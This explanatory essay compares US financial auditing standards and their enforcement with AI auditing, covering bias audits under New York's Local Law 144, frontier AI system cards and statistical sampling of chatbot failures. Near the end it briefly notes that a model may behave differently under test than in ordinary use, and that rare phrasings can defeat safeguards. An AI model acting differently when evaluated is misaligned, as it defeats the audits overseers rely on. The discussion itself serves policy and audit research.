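# Generally accepted auditing standards as a model for AI auditing

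## What are generally accepted auditing standards, and what gives them force?

Generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) are the rules that accountants in the United States follow when they audit financial statements. They cover the auditor's training and independence, the evidence an auditor must gather, and the final report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, issues them. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISA), which are similar in substance. People who want outsiders to check AI systems often refer to these rules. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), describes the financial regime as "an obvious referent for AI assurance".

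GAAS binds the auditor, who checks whether a company's financial statements follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). GAAP binds the company and determines, for instance, when a software firm may book a three-year subscription as revenue. Either can be broken without the other, so a company whose accounts follow GAAP may still get a careless audit. In a US financial audit, GAAP supplies what auditors call the criteria, the benchmarks they measure against.

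For companies listed in the US, according to the NTIA, the private Financial Accounting Standards Board writes GAAP, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up in 2002, writes the auditing standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees both boards. Under *AS 1000* (2024), the PCAOB's standard on an auditor's general duties, management is responsible for the financial statements and the auditor is responsible for the opinion on them.

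### The ten standards and what replaced them

A fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug wholesaler, did much to bring about written auditing standards. In December 1938 it emerged that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on the company's books did not exist. Its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented a trade in crude drugs, including the customers and the stock in Canadian warehouses. The auditors had checked the paperwork but had not inspected the stock or written to the customers, because auditing custom at the time did not require them to.

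The AICPA's forerunner made both steps normal practice in 1939. In 1941 the SEC began to require auditors to state in their reports whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards, which was awkward, since nobody had yet written down what those were. The institute's members approved nine standards in 1948 and added a tenth the following year. The list survives, in a later wording, in the PCAOB's *AU Section 150 Generally Accepted Auditing Standards*, a text that the board took over from the AICPA. In paraphrase, the general standards, which concern the auditor as a person, are these:

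1. The auditor has adequate technical training and proficiency.
2. The auditor keeps an independent attitude of mind in everything to do with the engagement.
3. The auditor takes due professional care over both the audit and the report.

The standards of fieldwork concern the examination itself:

4. The auditor plans the work adequately and supervises any assistants.
5. The auditor understands the company's internal control (the checks by which a company catches its own errors) well enough to decide what to test, when, and how much.
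6. The auditor gathers enough appropriate evidence, through inspection, observation, inquiry and confirmation, to have a reasonable basis for an opinion.

The standards of reporting concern what readers receive:

7. The report states whether the financial statements follow GAAP.
8. The report points out any place where the company did not apply those principles consistently with the year before.
9. Readers may take the disclosures in the statements as reasonably adequate unless the report states otherwise.
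10. The report gives an opinion on the statements as a whole or explains why the auditor cannot give one, and it makes clear what work the auditor did and how much responsibility the auditor accepts.

An auditor meets the ten standards by performing procedures, such as counting boxes in a warehouse, and the right procedures differ from one company to the next. The standards don't name these procedures; the detail is in numbered Statements on Auditing Standards. The Auditing Standards Board, a committee of the AICPA, drafts the Statements in open meetings, publishes them for comment and votes on them. Under the PCAOB text, an auditor must be ready to justify any departure from a Statement. The AICPA's interpretive guidance ranks below the Statements, and an auditor who doesn't apply it should be able to explain how the work still met the Statement. Textbooks, checklists and journal articles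 have no authority.

The AICPA no longer uses the numbered list of ten standards, but it has kept all the ideas behind them. Between 2004 and 2012 it redrafted its standards to make them clearer and bring them closer to the International Standards on Auditing (ISA). Under the new opening section, the auditor's two overall objectives are to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement and to report on them. Each later section has its own objective, followed by requirements, with the explanatory material kept separate.

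The PCAOB made the change later. In April 2003 the new board adopted the AICPA's existing GAAS as interim standards, according to PCAOB's *Pre-Reorganized Auditing Standards and Interpretations*. At the end of 2016 it dropped the section containing the ten standards. On 13 May 2024 it adopted AS 1000 (SEC, 2024), which brings together the general principles of independence, competence, due care, professional judgement, evidence and documentation. Much of AS 1000 restates the old general standards at greater length. For example, professional scepticism now includes assuming neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and allowing for the auditor's own bias. The first paragraph also gives auditors an obligation to protect investors that goes beyond their relationship with the company's managers.

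An American auditor today works under AICPA standards for a private company or a charity, and under PCAOB standards for a listed company or a registered securities broker. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, issues further standards for audits of government bodies. ISA, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), governs audits in well over a hundred countries, sometimes with local changes.

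Standard setters keep revising all of these sets. *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of public companies, lists a new AICPA standard on fraud, effective for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028. It also lists IAASB proposals, which include redefining audit evidence for a digital setting.

### One audit from start to finish

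Suppose a wholesaler of medical supplies with a pre-tax profit of $40 million wants an audit. The audit firm first decides whether to take the client. It checks whether any of its partners own shares in the company, whether it has staff who know the industry, and whether the managers seem honest. It also asks the previous auditor about disagreements. If the firm is satisfied, both sides sign a letter that sets the scope of the work.

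The auditors then study the business and ask where its financial statements might be wrong. Its stock sits in a dozen warehouses, and some of it expires. Its managers earn bonuses on sales, which gives them a reason to record sales early.

Auditors also set materiality, the size or kind of error that could change the decisions of people who rely on the statements. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $2 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of $40 million. Auditors usually use a lower figure when they test individual accounts, perhaps $1.4 million, because several small errors can add up to a material one. Even an error of $100,000 can be material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit.

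A simple formula, the audit risk model, connects the risk assessment to the amount of testing:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on financial statements that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that an account would contain such a misstatement if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Inherent and control risk belong to the company, so the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can lower detection risk by testing more items, testing closer to the year's end, or using stronger evidence.

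Suppose the auditors want audit risk on the wholesaler's stock to be at most 5%. They assess inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%, so their tests must catch a material error at least seven times out of eight.

The auditors can use a control risk of 0.5 only if they have evidence that the control works. They might pick forty deliveries and look for proof that someone matched the goods to the order each time. If the proof is often missing, they can no longer rely on the control. Control risk then rises to 1, the permitted detection risk halves to 0.0625, and the auditors must do more substantive testing, which means checking balances and transactions directly. They count stock in the warehouses, write to customers to confirm debts, and trace late-December sales to shipping records. Auditors generally give more weight to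 evidence that comes directly from an outsider than to a document the company produced.

Auditors rarely measure any of these inputs, so the decimals give a false impression of precision. Most firms grade the inputs as high, moderate or low and use the model to think about where to focus their effort. The factors are also not really independent, since a management willing to cheat both raises inherent risk and undermines the controls. The 5% is also easy to misread. It is the chance, judged before testing, that an error exists and that both the controls and the auditor's tests miss it. If the tests then find no error, the chance that one remains is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 7.7%, assuming that the tests never raise a false alarm.

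At the end, the auditors add up the errors they found and ask the company to correct them. If the errors left uncorrected are immaterial and the evidence is sufficient, they give an unqualified opinion (the AICPA and the IAASB call it "unmodified") that the statements present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. Otherwise they give one of three other opinions, depending on what went wrong and how much of the financial statements it affects.

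| | Material, but confined to part of the statements | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statements are wrong | Qualified opinion ("except for ...") | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Companies have strong reasons to make the corrections, so the great majority of listed companies get an unqualified opinion. The opinion gives reasonable assurance, which AS 1000 defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. It does not cover whether the business is well run or the shares are worth buying.

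### Beyond financial statements

Clients also ask accountants to vouch for things other than financial statements, such as greenhouse gas figures or the security of a data centre. Under professional standards, this work is called an attestation engagement. Demand is large. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023, 73% had an outsider give assurance on at least part of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

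The AICPA's attestation standards have three layers. The first applies to every engagement, the second depends on the level of service, and the third adds requirements for particular subjects. The client chooses the level of service. An examination gives reasonable assurance and ends in an opinion, much as an audit does. In a review, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem out of line, then gives limited assurance, typically by stating that he or she is not aware of any material changes that should be made. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the findings, but gives no assurance.

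The IAASB's counterpart is ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It also allows reasonable or limited assurance. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must establish that suitable criteria exist, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Practitioners who are not accountants may use ISAE 3000 if they meet ethical and quality rules at least as strict as the accounting profession's.

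The best-known attestation report in the technology industry is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). A cloud company cannot let every customer's auditor inspect its systems, so it hires a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) to examine its controls once and shows the report to customers. The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories, which IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017) lists as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the company chooses which of the others to include. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Because each company designs its own controls to meet the criteria, two companies with clean SOC 2 reports can have quite different protections.

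In February and March 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed rewriting the core attestation standards and adding two sections on sustainability reporting. One reason, according to the Journal of Accountancy, is that accountants had been borrowing from the auditing standards wherever the attestation standards gave no guidance, and not always in the same way. Comments closed on 30 June, and the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) lists 23 responses, most from accounting firms, professional societies and government auditors.

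GAO (2026) agreed that the draft aligns examinations with GAAS on reasonable assurance, but asked for a plan to keep them aligned when GAAS next changes. It objected to the draft standard for sustainability reviews because it believed the standard would require so much work that readers could mistake a review for a stronger form of assurance. The board expects to adopt a final version in 2027, effective 15 June 2029 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*).

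The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria separately and is taking comments on its proposal until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November it also proposed new rules for how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report, according to the same publication's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

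### What makes auditors comply

The most basic sanction for auditors who ignore these standards is the loss of their licence. In the US, only a licensed CPA or a firm of CPAs may sign an audit opinion. State boards grant the licence after a degree, a national examination and supervised experience, and they can revoke it. The AICPA's code of conduct requires members to follow its auditing standards, and state rules commonly impose the same duty on every licence holder.

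AS 1000 requires an auditor to be independent in fact and in appearance. An auditor appears independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, put specific independence rules into law for auditors of listed companies. Auditors may not keep a client's books or design its financial systems, and the lead partner must hand over to another partner after five years. A committee of the company's board, instead of its managers, hires the auditor and sets the fee, though the company still pays it.

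Standards also require the firm as a whole to run a system of quality management that covers whom it hires, which clients it accepts and how it reviews its own work. For firms under the PCAOB, a new standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB (2026) relaxed it in September to cut costs. Firms may choose the date of their annual self-evaluation and keep the records for five years instead of seven, and the outside quality function originally required of some firms is no longer mandatory. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026).

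Outsiders then check the firms. For audits of private companies, the profession does this itself through peer review. About every three years, accountants from another firm examine a sample of the work and grade it pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. Sarbanes-Oxley ended self-regulation for audits of listed companies. Firms that audit these companies must register with the PCAOB, which writes the standards, inspects the firms, investigates them and imposes penalties, up to barring a firm from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits and read the working papers, which is one reason documentation is so important in the standards. The board publishes the deficiencies it finds in those audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the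 firm fixes the problems within a year.

The same act widened what auditors examine. Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to give an opinion on that control too. The SEC has proposed exempting newly public companies of any size from the auditor requirement for five years. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), whose members earn fees from this work, objected that the exemption is too broad and would weaken a protection for investors.

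Finally, auditors can be sued or prosecuted. A client can sue for negligence. Investors who bought shares in a public offering can sue over false statements in the accounts that the auditor certified, and the auditor then has to prove that it investigated with reasonable care. Other investors have a harder case under federal law, because they must show that the auditor knew of the deception or was reckless about it. In all these cases GAAS is the natural standard for judging whether the auditor took proper care, so following it is a strong defence, though not a complete one. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the criminal convictions of three accountants even though expert witnesses had testified that their work met the profession's standards.

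## What did researchers find missing in AI auditing?

An AI audit is an evaluation of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with reported findings. When researchers began to study these audits closely, around 2020, anyone could perform one without a licence, and no outside inspector read the auditor's working papers.

The word "audit" had also reached AI from several fields that use it differently. Financial auditing took its modern form in Britain after an 1844 law required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditors in factories and airlines check whether an organisation follows the law and its own rules. Social scientists use the word for a kind of field experiment. In a well-known example from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding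 names drew 50% more calls from employers than similar ones with black-sounding names.

A financial auditor works with the client's cooperation, and a clean opinion reassures outsiders. A social scientist conducting an audit is often trying to expose wrongdoing. People call both kinds of work AI auditing, so the comparison with finance only partly holds. Financial and AI audits also differ in who demands them. Shareholders wanted audited accounts because their own money was at risk, while much of the pressure for AI audits comes from legislators, on behalf of people who may have no dealings with the developer.

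### Company principles instead of common criteria

In a US financial audit, the criteria come from GAAP. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) had no comparable criteria when they designed an audit for AI products in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and their audit is internal, meaning that a company's own employees examine a product before its launch. At least 63 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI by then, but critics found these principles vague. Raji and colleagues proposed that auditors judge a product against the company's own principles "in the absence of more formalized and universal standards".

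The audit has five stages. Two imaginary products illustrate them: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and a tool that screens for child abuse.

1. Scoping: the auditors ask what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it could harm. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping: they establish who built what, interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures. A false alarm from the abuse tool could break up a family, and a missed case could cost a child's life.
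3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the engineers should have produced, such as "datasheets" about the training data and "model cards" about the model's performance and intended uses. Sometimes they have to write the missing ones themselves.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, for instance with pictures designed to confuse the smile detector, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
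5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth might need more varied training data. The company might cancel the abuse tool altogether.

An accountant would recognise the planning and the documentation. But a company that writes its own criteria can choose lenient ones, and two companies' audits will not be comparable. Raji and colleagues also do not say how much worse a system may perform for one group than for another before the auditor objects. They point to the risk thresholds of safety engineering as a model but suggest no figure, whereas financial auditors have a rule of thumb for materiality.

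The paper never mentions GAAS. Its section on finance draws on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and on IIA 2300, a standard from the Institute of Internal Auditors. IIA 2300 requires internal auditors to gather and record enough information to meet the audit's objectives. Internal auditors are employees of the company they examine, and they can usually see any record and question anyone. Raji and colleagues wanted the same access for AI auditors, because outsiders often see only a model's outputs. They acknowledge the drawback that an internal auditor shares the company's interests.

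### A field without shared standards

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations in or near AI auditing, conducted ten interviews and received 152 replies to a questionnaire. Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an audit, and 90 were in the US, so the survey's percentages describe a small, mostly US-based group.

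Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most built their own, often for a single type of product. The head of internal audit at a social media company told the interviewers there were "literally no standards". Among all respondents, 75% said regulation of AI audits was absent or barely present, and 1% thought it was sufficient.

Compulsory audits had the support of 95% of respondents, with 53% wanting them only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all systems. This support is less surprising given that some respondents sell audits. They disagreed about whether the law should define an audit; 47% wanted a definition, and 53% preferred standards and guidelines without one. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, expected disingenuous businesses to rush in if the law required "audits" without defining them. Cathy O'Neil, who runs another audit firm, ORCAA,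 feared that lawmakers would choose too narrow a definition.

GAAS avoids part of this dilemma by leaving the choice of procedures to the auditor's judgement. That freedom is tolerable because inspectors, licensing boards and courts can question the judgement later, but AI auditors had no such oversight.

Accreditation, the nearest thing to a CPA licence, was among the least popular of 13 proposals, and 75 respondents put it last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues accept that it could become a rubber stamp. It could also shut out journalists, academics and community groups, who have exposed some of the best-known failures. The newsroom ProPublica, for example, showed that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend considering accreditation, because many auditors doubted the rigour of their peers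 and expected companies to run cursory audits if they could. A professional association, a public agency or an international standards body might accredit auditors. The researchers cite American securities laws as precedent for compulsory audits, but they don't call for GAAS.

They also sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. The company's own staff perform a first-party audit, a contractor performs a second-party audit, and someone with no contract performs a third-party audit. By these definitions, an accounting firm paid by its client is a second-party auditor, and they place Deloitte UK's AI ethics lead, one of their interviewees, in that group. Accountants would call the same firm an external auditor and, if it followed the rules, an independent one. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, depart further from accountants' usage and class anyone under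 contract to the audited company as an internal auditor.

Companies can exploit this confusion. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, paid academics to audit its product and marketed the result as a "third-party audit", even though several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter. HireVue, a competitor, hired ORCAA to do an audit, and critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and restricting access to the report with a non-disclosure agreement. Under GAAS, the auditor's report states the opinion and describes the work behind it, which makes it harder for the client to overstate the findings.

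Outside auditors also had trouble getting access. In the survey, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked data or technical access they needed, while no first-party auditor did (each group had 16 members or fewer). Most auditors had little power after an audit, and 80% had recommended changes that nobody made. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their process, four linked to results.

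Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, as well as audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultants, and found that only some of these led to consequences such as a redesign or a ban. These auditors could not put pressure on a company the way financial auditors can, by issuing a qualified or adverse opinion that the company's investors and lenders will read.

### New York requires audits

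New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) put compulsory AI audits into practice. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

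The city said much less about how to do the work. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that its rules leave the auditor, or some standards body, to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The bias auditors had no text comparable in authority to the Statements on Auditing Standards, which accountants can consult on such questions.

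In late 2023, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools whose output decides the outcome, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

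The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, possibly on their lawyers' advice. Wright and colleagues estimate that fines for breaking the law come to at most $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on the company's own website could help a plaintiff in a much larger discrimination case.

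In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every poor result. But 54% had at least one ratio above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. The rules also allow invented "test data" when real data are too scarce, and at least one auditor produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator, which means the results contain no information about how the tool treats anybody.

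Missing data did the most damage. In 83% of audits the auditor did not know the race or sex of some candidates, and in several the unknown candidates far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Take a group with *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and suppose that all *x* unknown applicants belong to it too. The group's true selection rate then lies within these limits:

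s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit if it selected them all. If the example above also included 20 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. With the men's rate held at 0.5, the impact ratio could then be between 0.67 and 1, instead of 0.8.

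Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants will rarely all come from one group. If they have the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure drops to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt for a published audit. An accountant missing this much data would normally have to issue a qualified opinion or disclaim an opinion. The New York auditors had no such obligation, and one of them gave a "passed" rating to tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants.

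The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of that enforcement and concluded it was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and vendors. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, is one of the busiest Local Law 144 auditors.

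Auditing standards would have fixed only some of these problems. Rules on evidence and reporting could have prevented the random scores and the unearned passes. But the city still would not have known which employers use a covered tool, and reluctant employers could still have withheld their results, because those problems come from weaknesses in the law and its enforcement. A company listed in the US cannot avoid an audit this way, because the SEC requires audited accounts whether or not the company thinks it needs them.

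### Auditing more than the model

Researchers call a bias audit under Local Law 144 technology-oriented because it examines only a tool's outputs. Outsiders can often do this kind of audit without the developer's help, and it is good at exposing discrimination. A process-oriented audit examines how an organisation builds, tests and monitors its systems. It can trace the cause of discrimination, such as unrepresentative training data, but the auditor needs internal access to the company. Financial auditors combine the two approaches when they test both a client's controls and its transactions.

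Jakob Mökander and colleagues have worked on a combined auditing scheme for generative AI, which produces text or images. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) summarises its three layers. A model audit considers how the data affect the model's design and training, an application audit examines the effects of a product built on the model, and a governance audit reviews how the provider controls access to the model. This complicates the work of standard setters, because criteria for training data would not suit a hospital's chatbot.

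Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi also studied an "ethics-based" audit of the drug company AstraZeneca. Such audits use voluntary principles as their criteria, in this case the company's own, much as Raji and colleagues had proposed. Outside partners had supplied some of AstraZeneca's training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

Davis and colleagues' own review, from August 2026, covers audits of how such parts work together, which they call system integration audits. They screened 4,259 documents, kept 58, and compared these with practice in aerospace, where auditors are independent outsiders, follow a recognised standard or certification scheme, and test the whole system when the risk lies there. The AI documents met the last condition, since the reviewers had chosen them for it. But over half specify no explicit auditor role, nearly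 three quarters use an internal approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification.

About two thirds of the documents (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an audit instead of applying an existing method, so there is little evidence yet of how these audits work in practice. The review may understate later developments because its searches ended in November 2024 and it leaves out the technical standards of the large engineering bodies. Across the documents it covers, auditors are expected to assess 33 qualities, from accuracy and fairness to whether software versions match. Most of the documents divide the auditing among several people, such as developers, doctors and users, without making clear who is responsible for the result.

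## Which parts of a financial audit can be applied to an AI system?

Each element of a financial audit, from management's claim to the auditor's opinion, has some counterpart in AI. The claims and the evidence carry over fairly well, but AI auditors have not agreed on criteria or on what counts as material, so it is hard to say what an opinion would mean.

### The claim

When a large AI developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the developer's tests and the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats system cards as the counterpart of financial statements. It treats safety and security measures, along with records of how the company used its computing power, as the counterpart of internal controls. An auditor would check whether the card is accurate and whether the safeguards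 work.

The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain business if companies adopted the proposal.

System cards are only loosely comparable to financial statements. Accounting rules set what a financial statement must contain, so a company cannot leave out its debts, but a developer largely decides what goes into a system card. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit how outside testers did their work. A developer could also make a claim as trivial as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", and the public would learn almost nothing from an auditor confirming it.

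A card usually covers one system, whereas a company's accounts cover the whole group, so Brundage and colleagues want audits of the whole company. A developer may also run research models, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without any safeguards. An audit of the flagship chatbot alone could miss these risks, much as an audit of one well-run subsidiary could miss problems elsewhere in the group.

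### Criteria

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a "criterion audit" that borrows from financial auditing. An independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another framework. The criteria must be public, and precise enough for the auditor to decide from the evidence whether the system meets each one. All the authors work for BABL AI, a company that has used the method for New York bias audits since 2022. The audit has five steps:

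1. Scoping: the auditor learns how the system works and where the company uses it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. Documentation: the company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor asks for more where necessary and forms a preliminary view.
3. Verification: the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
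4. Reporting: the auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and an opinion. The company may correct factual errors first.
5. Certification: the system receives a certificate that shows the outcome.

One way to apply a financial audit to an AI system is for the company to test its own system and the auditor to check the testing. Lam and colleagues prefer this because auditors who ran the tests would have to judge their own work, but they accept that direct testing by auditors protects better against rubber-stamping. Financial auditors often test things directly. For example, when a company counts its stock, its auditors watch and recount some of the items themselves.

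The team wrote 14 criteria for New York's Local Law 144. Eight concern the bias calculation, such as which data the company used and whether it disclosed the impact ratios. Three require someone in the company to be accountable for bias, and three require a risk assessment. The law requires neither, but Lam and colleagues argue that a ratio can mislead without them. Suppose a hiring tool shows recruiters several pages of candidates, and those on the first page get most of the interviews. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment can ask whether the ratio accounts for it.

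None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, because the law doesn't set one. A tool that strongly favoured men could apparently pass the audit if the company had measured and disclosed the disparity properly.

The paper also confuses accounting standards with auditing standards. It expands GAAS as "generally accepted accounting standards" instead of "generally accepted auditing standards", and it credits the IAASB with the International Financial Reporting Standards, the accounting rules that listed companies follow in most countries outside the US. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes those rules, while the IAASB writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISA).

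Auditing standards are separate from accounting principles (GAAP), and the difference matters for AI. The American accountants who approved auditing standards in 1948 did not have to decide in the same document how a company should value its inventory. AI lacks both kinds of rule, and writing one would not supply the other. For example, a rule on how many prompts to test would not settle what failure rate is acceptable. The five steps of the criterion audit are a draft of auditing standards, while its 14 criteria are closer to GAAP, though they cover only one city's law.

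For frontier systems, Brundage and colleagues find no criteria that are both widely accepted and detailed enough to use. They suggest that auditors draw on regulations, international standards, industry practice and the audited company's own commitments until better criteria exist.

### Materiality

Financial auditors can add errors up because they measure nearly all of them in money. If a company overstates its inventory by $100,000 and the amount customers owe it by $50,000, the total error is $150,000, which the auditor can compare with the year's profit. AI failures have no common unit. A chatbot might get a date wrong, insult a user or explain how to culture a pathogen, and one failure of the last kind could matter more than a million wrong dates. Financial auditors occasionally face this problem too, such as when a small payment turns out to be a bribe.

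Lam and colleagues list tests of statistical significance among the ways to judge materiality, but these tests measure whether chance could easily explain a result, not whether the result is large enough to matter. Suppose a tool selects 50% of half a million men and 49.7% of half a million women. The difference is statistically significant, but few people would worry about an impact ratio of 0.994.

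Brundage and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on how much a model must change before an old audit no longer applies. For now, the practical course is to set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

### Evidence

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives a prohibited answer to at most 1% of questions about prescription drugs. The developer's policy defines a prohibited answer as one that recommends a dose. An auditor draws 300 questions about prescription drugs at random, puts them to the chatbot and finds no prohibited answers.

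If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher rate it would be smaller still. The result therefore supports the claim at 95% confidence. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean sample at that level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

This is good evidence by accounting standards. Auditors use the same arithmetic when they test a company's controls, and if they checked forty deliveries at a wholesaler and found no errors, they could only put an upper limit of about 7% on the error rate.

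A single failure among the 300 answers would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the auditor could no longer support the claim. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 questions. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance, since anyone who keeps drawing questions until the result passes will eventually get a pass. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their test plans before they see results. Stricter claims require many more questions. For a limit of one failure in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 answers with no failures.

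The calculation also assumes the auditor recognises every prohibited answer. If the auditor misses one in five, the same clean sample supports a limit of only about 1.2%. And it assumes the chatbot behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use, which evaluators of advanced models cannot take for granted.

Even a perfect test would apply only to the questions from which the auditor drew the sample. An accountant can sample from a ledger that lists every transaction, but nobody has a list of the questions that users will ask next month. A sample of questions in English does not show how well the chatbot answers in Swahili. Failures can also cluster. An overall failure rate of 1% could mean that the chatbot fails half the time on 2% of questions, perhaps those from people in distress.

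Users who search for failures are a harder problem. A particular phrasing might defeat the safeguards every time but occur in only one question in a million. A random sample of 300 questions would have a 0.03% chance of including it, yet anyone who found it on a forum could use it at will. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to borrow from penetration testing, in which experts attack a computer system with the owner's permission. This finds weaknesses that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. And if the experts find no weaknesses, people with more skill, time or money still might.

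A week later, the developer updates the model. The auditor's 300 answers came from the old version, so the confidence calculation does not apply to the new one. Annual accounts do not have this problem because they describe a finished period. Nothing the company does in February changes how much stock it held on 31 December.

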